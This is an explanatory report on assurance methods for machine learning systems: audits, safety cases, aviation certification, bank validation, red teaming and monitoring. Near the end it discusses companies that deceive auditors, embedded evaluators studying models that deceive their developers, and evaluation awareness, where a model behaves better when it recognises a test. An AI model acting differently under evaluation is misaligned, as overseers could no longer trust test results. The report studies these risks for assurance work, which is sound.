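A robustness audit is one form of assurance, which is any process that gives justified confidence in a system. Depending on the industry, a developer may also have to write a safety case, obtain an aviation certificate or pass a bank's model validation, on top of any conformity assessment under the EU AI Act. Red teaming and monitoring provide further evidence. A model can do well under one of these approaches and badly under another because they assess different things.

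| Approach | Question | Evidence | Who judges | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness audit | Does the evidence support this robustness claim? | Tests, proofs, logs and documents | An auditor | Before use and after changes | Harm from conditions outside the claim |
| Safety case | Is the whole system safe enough for this use? | An argument that links claims to tests, analyses and records | Whoever has to accept the risk, often a regulator | During development, with updates in use | Hazards its writers never considered |
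| Aviation certification | Did the developer meet every requirement with enough rigour? | Requirements, records that trace them to the product, and tests | The aviation authority | Before the system flies | Behaviour that no requirement describes |
| Bank model validation | Is the model sound and suitable for this business use? | Design reviews, tests and real outcomes | Experts with enough independence from the developers | Usually before first use, then repeatedly | Manipulation, and harm that costs the bank little |
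| Red teaming | Can skilled people make the system fail? | Examples of failures | The red team, though the developer decides what to fix | Usually before release | How often failures happen in use |
| Monitoring | Is the system still working? | Live inputs, outputs and outcomes | The organisation that uses the system | After deployment | Mistakes whose outcomes nobody sees |

### Safety cases and AMLAS

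A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers start with a claim about the whole system and divide it into smaller claims until a test result or other evidence can support each one directly. Engineers used safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear power before anyone applied them to machine learning.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method developed at the University of York for the machine learning part of a safety case. AMLAS has six stages and combines templates for the argument with a process for producing the evidence. The table applies the six stages to the weld inspection model, assuming that a bad weld could injure someone. As before, the factory makes 10,000 bad welds a year and can tolerate ten of them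 reaching customers.

| Stage | Work on the weld model | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | Engineers work out how a missed weld could hurt someone | Safety depends on the model catching bad welds |
| 2. Safety requirements | They set a limit of 1 missed bad weld in 1,000, with camera noise up to level 15 | A model within this limit keeps the system safe enough |
| 3. Data management | They collect and label photographs of many kinds of weld at realistic noise levels | The data represent the factory |
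| 4. Model learning | They train several models and choose one | The chosen model appears to meet the limit |
| 5. Model verification | Independent testers try it on new photographs | The model meets the limit on inputs it has never seen |
| 6. Model deployment | Engineers install it and check the noise from the real cameras | The model still meets the limit in the factory |

A robustness result becomes part of the argument at stage five. Ashmore and colleagues describe part of that stage as an independent examination of properties, including robustness, that the developers considered during training. They want the evidence to cover every operating condition in the intended use and testers to report failures in enough detail for developers to fix the causes. If the model misses none of 2,995 bad welds photographed at realistic noise levels up to 15, the testers can support the stage-five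 claim with 95% confidence.

That result can be correct even if the system is unsafe. Suppose the cameras exceed noise level 15 for 2% of bad welds, or 200 a year, and the model misses a tenth of those, letting 20 through. At the permitted miss rate, up to about 10 of the other 9,800 also get through. Customers could receive about 30 bad welds a year, three times what the factory can tolerate. An auditor who judged only the robustness claim would still have been right to pass the model. The writers of a safety case also need evidence of how often the cameras exceed noise level 15.

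The wider system also needs its own argument. The York researchers later published SACE, an eight-stage method for a whole autonomous system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains that SACE sits above AMLAS. For the factory, a system-level argument would cover what happens after the model flags a weld, such as whether workers remove the part.

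A safety case can look complete and still be wrong because nobody thought of a hazard, such as oil on the lens. The people who write the case also usually want the system approved, so a reviewer should look for missing hazards as well as check the evidence for the hazards it lists.

### Certification in aviation

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how engineers develop it. The engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the result. The required rigour depends on how dangerous a failure would be, and level A is the strictest. If a conventional loan program had to refuse anyone under 18, an assessor using aviation methods could find the line of code that enforces the rule and the test that checks it.

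Delseny and colleagues argue that learned models fit this system badly because training involves chance and because a model's behaviour comes mainly from data instead of written instructions. Their 2021 white paper lists seven main challenges for certification, including robustness and "specifiability", the difficulty of stating what the model should do. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write the rules themselves. Nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway, for example, so the training images have to serve as part of the specification.

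Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neural networks undermine the usual checks because people can't interpret the networks' parameters. An assessor could not, for example, find the parameter that enforces an age limit.

Coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, also stops being useful for a neural network. If the conventional loan program has a special rule for missing incomes and every test application includes an income, the code for that rule never runs, and the tester can see that it was missed. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage without showing how the model handles missing incomes.

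Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) approach, called learning assurance, developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. They document the data and training behind each version and test it on independent data. Engineers often train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer on the aircraft, so they also have to show that the conversion did not make the model worse. A robustness audit of the original model could miss a fault that the conversion introduced.

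According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models that learn from labelled examples and finish learning before use, and will not accept machine learning in components at levels A and B. EASA (2026) states in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how developers have linked that evidence to the safety assessment.

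EASA's detailed rules are still a proposal, which it published in November 2025 in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by interacting with its environment, and on operations where no human user is present. Consultation on that draft closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026).

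Developers know they have to demonstrate robustness, but not which tests will be enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. European and American engineers are writing a joint standard, ED-324, that could help. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first version will cover only levels C and D.

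The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on evaluating the finished product. The FAA's own approach is close to a robustness audit. It expects developers to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity to changes in the input, and to provide evidence from the deployed system.

The FAA has also been learning from individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how the company could show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes. They chose this function because the pilot makes the decision, so a mistake would do little harm. The network still had to meet the same safety standard as conventional software at its level.

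### Model validation in banks

Bank validators combine a review of the model's design with outcome analysis and continued monitoring. They can find some faults before running the model. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but add nothing once the validator accounts for income and credit history. A validator could check the loan model's branch code this way.

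The April 2026 document is still the US guidance in force. When three federal agencies issued it, they withdrew the 2011 guidance and several older documents. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), these included the 1997 guidance that one of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, used for examining credit scoring models.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends more rigorous oversight for models that matter more, based on their purpose and how much business relies on them. A model used to decide $2 billion of mortgages would normally deserve more testing than one used to decide $2 million of bicycle loans.

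The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also advise banks to consider their models together. Suppose a bank's loan, fraud and credit limit models all take income data from the same feed. A fault in the feed could disrupt all three at once, even if each had passed a separate audit in which the other two worked normally.

Banks use the word "audit" differently. Under the guidance, an internal audit department generally checks whether the bank manages model risk rigorously, without repeating the validators' work. A validator would therefore usually test whether wrong incomes change loan decisions, and an internal auditor would check whether the bank had done that testing properly. A lender that asks its audit department for a "robustness audit" should specify which of the two it wants.

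Under the guidance, banks choose their own tests. The guidance isn't enforceable, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences. A bank that follows this definition closely may give little attention to a good borrower whom the model wrongly refuses, because losing one customer costs the bank little.

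The guidance doesn't apply to the lender's customer service agent, but KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on generative and agentic AI.

### Red teaming

Members of a red team can change their approach as they learn. For the loan model, they might try different combinations of false income, debt and loan purpose until it approves a weak application.

As with other hand-picked cases, the results don't show how often customers will cause the same failure. If 40 of 200 attempts succeed, the team may have found one trick and repeated it with small variations.

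Two teams that work separately can estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so its 10 are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about four. The estimate assumes that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the hardest ones, so the true number is probably higher.

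An auditor can measure how often a trick found by a red team works. If the team finds that changing the loan purpose to "medical" often reverses a refusal, the auditor can make that change to 1,000 randomly chosen refusals. If 30 become approvals, the trick works on about 3% of refused applications. The auditor still won't know how many applicants will try it, but the lender can estimate its losses if, say, one in ten does.

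### Monitoring

Monitoring covers conditions that nobody thought to test, because it uses the model's real inputs and results. A bank can track the mix of applicants, the share it approves and the share who default.

The main disadvantage is delay. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month, a fault raises the default rate from 5% to 8%, and defaults take a year to appear. By the time the first defaults appear, the lender will have made 12,000 loans with the faulty model and can expect 360 extra defaults. It may notice a change in the mix of applicants within a month, but not every fault causes such a change.

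Monitoring also can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a model that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers can have an excellent record. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. This gives the most direct evidence available, but some of those borrowers will default.

To reduce the harm from delay, the lender can run a new model alongside its existing process for a few months without acting on the predictions. The lender would then see how the model responds to real applications before it affects any customer, but would still have to wait to see which loans default.

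### Taking the loan model through each approach

Suppose the loan model has six faults. For each fault, the table lists the approach best suited to catch it and one that could easily miss it.

| Fault | Best placed to catch it | Could easily miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Some income errors within 5% push accuracy below 88% | Robustness audit, which tests this exact claim | Monitoring, because the lender may not know which incomes are wrong |
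| The branch code predicts default only because a local factory closed | Bank validation, which checks whether each feature makes sense | Red teaming, because an applicant can't easily exploit it |
| A false income and a false loan purpose together reverse many refusals | Red teaming, which looks for such combinations | Bank validation, if it uses only random noise |
| The live software treats monthly income as annual income | Aviation-style certification, which checks the model after installation | Robustness audit, if it tests only the original model |
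| Self-employed borrowers start to default more often after launch | Monitoring, once the defaults appear | Certification, because the model worked as required when assessed |
| Staff skip payslip checks when busy, so many income errors exceed 5% | Safety case, which needs evidence that the checks happen | Robustness audit, which may take the 5% limit as given |

Several approaches could catch the mistake with monthly incomes. Monitoring would probably reveal it within days, because the average income would suddenly fall by more than 90%. Certification should prevent it from reaching customers, but few lenders would pay for that level of rigour. A cheaper precaution is to send a few applications with known results through the live system before opening it to the public.

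An auditor could also catch the missing payslip checks by asking for evidence that 5% is a realistic limit, but this depends on the scope of the audit. If the lender supplies the limit and asks only whether the model can cope with it, the auditor can answer correctly without speaking to the staff.

All six approaches could miss one kind of fault. Suppose the lender has always refused recent immigrants. The test data then can't show whether they repay loans, and monitoring won't either if the new model also refuses them. A red team that tries to get bad loans approved has no reason to examine refusals. Validators or the writers of a safety case might notice the gap, but only if they ask who is missing from the data.

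### A separate audit or one part of a safety case?

The argument for a separate audit is that a good development process can produce a bad model. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers whose development records would have been identical except for the random seed, so an assessor could have found the ones that did worst on pixelated images only by testing them. The FAA has a similar concern about ED-324.

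Separating the audit from the safety case also helps keep the verdict unbiased. A team that has spent months on a safety case has a strong incentive to explain away a failed robustness test near the end. An outside auditor has less reason to do so, especially if the contract specifies in advance the claim to be tested and allows the auditor to publish a failure.

The argument for making the audit part of a safety case is that nobody can choose the right robustness claim by looking at the model alone. The lender's 5% limit depends on how well its staff check payslips, and the 88% minimum should depend on what bad loans and wrongful refusals cost. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can also arise from interactions between parts of a system, so tests of the model may not support a conclusion about the whole system. The weld model could pass its audit and 30 bad welds a year could still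 reach customers.

A separate audit can also be too strict. If experienced staff review every decision, the lender may be able to use a model that would be unacceptable on its own. Similarly, EASA says that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses in its work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The reviewers must really be independent, though, because staff who approve whatever the model recommends add no protection.

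The two arguments are compatible because one is mainly about who should judge the model and the other is about the purpose of the judgement. The writers of a safety case can derive the claim from the harm a failure would cause, and an independent auditor can then test the finished model against it. If the model fails, the writers can add a safeguard or reject the model, but they can't change the auditor's result. This is the better arrangement for a system that could injure people.

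A full safety case is probably excessive for the loan model. The lender could get much of the benefit by attaching a short list of conditions to the audit report, such as "staff check every payslip" and "the live system uses annual income", and making a named person responsible for each.

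## Is there evidence that robustness audits work?

A robustness audit works if the audited models fail less often in use than they would have without it. There is little public evidence on whether this happens. Researchers know more about what practitioners think an audit should include and how developers can hide problems from auditors.

### What practitioners think an audit should include

The fullest study of this comes from Owotogbe and colleagues. They screened 2,890 academic records, reviewed 606 in full and kept 74. They drew 43 requirements from these and sorted them into three dimensions.

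| Dimension | Requirements | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | Rules, roles and skills | Someone independent reviews the work |
| Functional | 22 | The audit's activities and evidence | Auditors check the test data for errors |
| Quality | 5 | Whether the audit is practical | The audit fits the available time and budget |

Their search terms may have shaped this list. They searched only for papers that mentioned practitioners and either interviews or surveys, because broader searches returned too much irrelevant work. They acknowledge that this could have excluded technical research on robustness. The list has eight requirements on standards and governance, but only one that covers noise, adversarial examples, stress cases and distribution shift. They deliberately left the choice of method open, so the lender would still have to work out how to test its loan model.

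The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings and disagreed in 5.9%. The table shows the three requirements with the most support, the two with the least, and the one on independent review.

| Requirement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit tools work with the system's infrastructure | 88.3% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
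| Auditors check the quality of the data | 87.5% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| The report documents risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| The audit includes independent review | 75.8% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| Training methods address robustness problems | 73.4% | 21.1% | 5.5% |
| Stakeholders take part according to risk | 71.9% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

Even a random sample of this size would give each agreement figure a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points, so the order of most requirements could be due to chance. Independent review only just reached the 75% agreement that the researchers required for "strongly supported", and would have missed it if two fewer people had agreed. Few respondents opposed it, but a fifth were neutral.

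Training methods may have received a low rating because the requirement in the published ratings is to apply them, which is normally the developer's job. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final version, the auditor's task is to assess whether the training solved the problem.

Most of the written comments asked for refinements to the requirements. Several respondents wanted lighter audits for low-risk systems, and some wanted common measures but didn't want everyone to have to use the same tools. Two pointed out that the list didn't cover outside components, such as a hosted language model or a cloud service. The researchers added a 44th requirement for these, which also requires auditors to state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusions. They added it after the survey, so respondents didn't rate it.

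The responses are a weak guide to what experienced auditors think. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 8.3% responded. In the final sample of 128, 40% had less than a year of experience in robustness assessment or auditing, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only 42 people in the sample said they had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment.

The format also made it easy to agree, because respondents could endorse all 43 requirements without saying which ones to drop when money runs short. A lender would learn more from a survey that asked each respondent to divide 100 hours of work among the requirements. Deloitte, whose German branch described AI Qualify, helped fund the study but had no role in its design, its analysis or the decision to publish.

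Even a perfect survey of experts would not show whether audits work, because it would measure only opinion. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their requirements improve real audits, let alone whether the audited systems become more robust.

### Results from practice

Confiance.ai's engineers tried their procedure in industry. Awadid and Robert mention trials on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection, and say that feedback from companies led to improvements in tools such as AIMOS. This suggests that engineers were able to use the procedure. But the results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many faults the procedure found or whether the models that passed later worked well in factories.

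Other frameworks provide even less evidence. Deloitte's paper on AI Qualify reports no trial, and Raji and colleagues illustrated their internal audit with two imaginary clients.

The AuditAI researchers tried their verified pneumonia classifier on X-rays from another collection, which came closer to testing whether a verdict holds up. But those X-rays came from a dataset, not from a hospital using the classifier. The credit experiments on Lending Club and Taiwanese data have the same limitation, because they used historical records and no lender acted on the results.

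The Catalan prison study did use real-world outcomes, which shows that researchers can get such data. But Singh and Castillo had no earlier robustness verdict to compare with the outcomes, so they can't show whether an audit would have predicted RisCanvi's failures.

### What limited access can hide

An auditor can also reach the wrong verdict because they have too little access to the system. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors with only black-box access can't study the parts of a system separately. Suppose the lender's customer service agent has a filter that blocks messages containing known malicious phrases. If 500 malicious messages all fail, a black-box auditor can't tell whether the agent resisted them or never received them. An attacker who finds a phrase the filter doesn't recognise might succeed at once. An auditor who could switch off the filter would find this weakness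 much sooner.

Casper and colleagues support their case for wider access mainly with research on individual techniques. A more direct test would be to audit the same systems at several levels of access and count how many verdicts change.

Developers have reasons to refuse wider access, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. Auditors can run their analyses through a remote interface that doesn't let them copy the parameters, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The researchers compare this on-site work to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. They also recommend borrowing from financial auditing, where US law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest. They expect developers to keep access narrow unless the law requires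 them to widen it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box audits work on any kind of model and produce results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The second advantage depends on the auditor and the customers receiving answers from the same system.

### Developers who deceive the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could cheat in a fairness audit, in which an auditor checks whether a model gives favourable answers equally often to different groups. The company could adjust the model's answers during the audit to make the groups look equal, while still giving customers the original model. The paper mentions reports that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study of its effects, although such a difference isn't necessarily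 deliberate.

An auditor's best defence against a company that manipulates its model's answers is to know some of the correct answers in advance. Changing answers to make them look fair usually introduces mistakes, so a manipulated model may look suspiciously inaccurate. But this works only if the auditor keeps the data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, if any exist. A public dataset therefore gives an auditor no protection against a company that knows the auditor is relying on it.

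Private data may not be enough either. In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the researchers increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness that companies could hide fell towards zero on the task of recognising whether someone was smiling. In the other three settings shown, companies could still hide some. Even an honest company's model makes many mistakes on harder tasks, so a few extra ones don't stand out.

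A similar deception is possible in robustness audits, although these numbers don't apply to them. Suppose an auditor sends the lender each application twice, once with the correct income and once with an error of 5%. The lender's software could recognise the pairs and return the same decision for both. The model would look perfectly stable, and the auditor couldn't detect the deception by comparing the decisions with the right answers, because the copied decisions would be as accurate as the originals.

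To prevent this, the auditor could submit the two versions weeks apart through the channel ordinary customers use, changing names and other harmless details. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the company receives all the test cases together and can recognise them, which is the worst case for an auditor. Cryptographic methods can help show that a company's answers are faithful, but the researchers describe these methods as intrusive and not yet adopted. The auditor should also be able to repeat some of the tests without warning, in case the company changes the model later.

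### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began giving outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

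These evaluators' work tests whether better access leads to different conclusions, but it is not evidence that robustness audits succeed, because they mainly study risks such as models that deceive or undermine their developers. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

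Limits on publication can also make an audit's conclusions hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence, so readers know the evidence exists but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

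OpenAI made agreements with four outside organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, with access limited to an agreed scope. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

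Evaluators inside the company can also examine more than the final model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before releasing it. It also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation of testing only the finished model. A model that behaves better during tests could mislead an auditor even if its developer is honest.

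Access will achieve little if nobody acts on the findings, a concern Apollo raises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating problems. The companies could also measure the value of access directly by asking evaluators to record one verdict based on public evidence and a second after seeing the internal evidence, then publishing how often the two differ.

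### Measuring whether audits reduce failures

Before anyone measures the benefits of audits, it would help to know whether different auditors reach the same verdict. Owotogbe and colleagues propose giving several auditors the same system and comparing the tests they choose, the evidence they request and their conclusions. Only some of the auditors would use the list of requirements, to test whether it makes a difference.

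The researchers would have to account for agreement by chance. If two auditors each passed 80% of models at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agreement rate of 70% would therefore be barely better than chance, and whether a model passed would depend mostly on which auditor the lender hired.

A second study could use models that companies have already retired. Auditors would examine the version of each model that first went into use, without knowing how it later performed. Researchers would then compare the auditors' verdicts with the records of how the models performed. Suppose the results for 200 models looked like this.

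| Auditors' verdict | Models | Broke their robustness claim in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Fail | 50 | 15 (30%) |

In this invented example, models that failed the audit were three times as likely as those that passed to fall short of their claimed robustness, so the verdicts were informative. But half of the models that fell short had passed. The study would also leave out models that developers rejected before launch, and it couldn't show whether companies would have acted on a failing verdict.

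Only a trial could show whether audits prevent failures. Comparing companies that commission audits with companies that don't would be misleading, because careful companies are probably more likely to commission them. A regulator or a network of hospitals could instead randomly assign half of the models about to enter use to an independent audit and the rest to the usual checks.

The researchers would define a failure in advance, such as accuracy below the level in the robustness claim. A separate team would check a random sample of real cases from every hospital for a year, without knowing which models the auditors had examined. If an audit kept a model out of use, the team would count the errors of whatever the hospital used instead, since a doctor or an older model might do worse. The researchers should also record how much the audits cost and how long they delayed good models.

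The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of models fail within a year after the usual checks, and audits reduce this to 10%. The trial would need about 200 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If audits reduced the rate from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 in each group. Few companies have that many models, so several would have to share their results. A regulator that wanted every model audited could audit them in random order and compare those it had already audited with those it hadn't.

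The EU AI Act may provide a cheaper comparison. Its robustness requirement generally won't cover loan models already in use on 2 December 2027, so researchers could compare models launched shortly before and after that date. However, lenders choose when to launch, and those with weak models might launch early to avoid the requirement. The Act also lets lenders assess their own loan models, so the comparison would measure the effect of the law more than that of independent audits.
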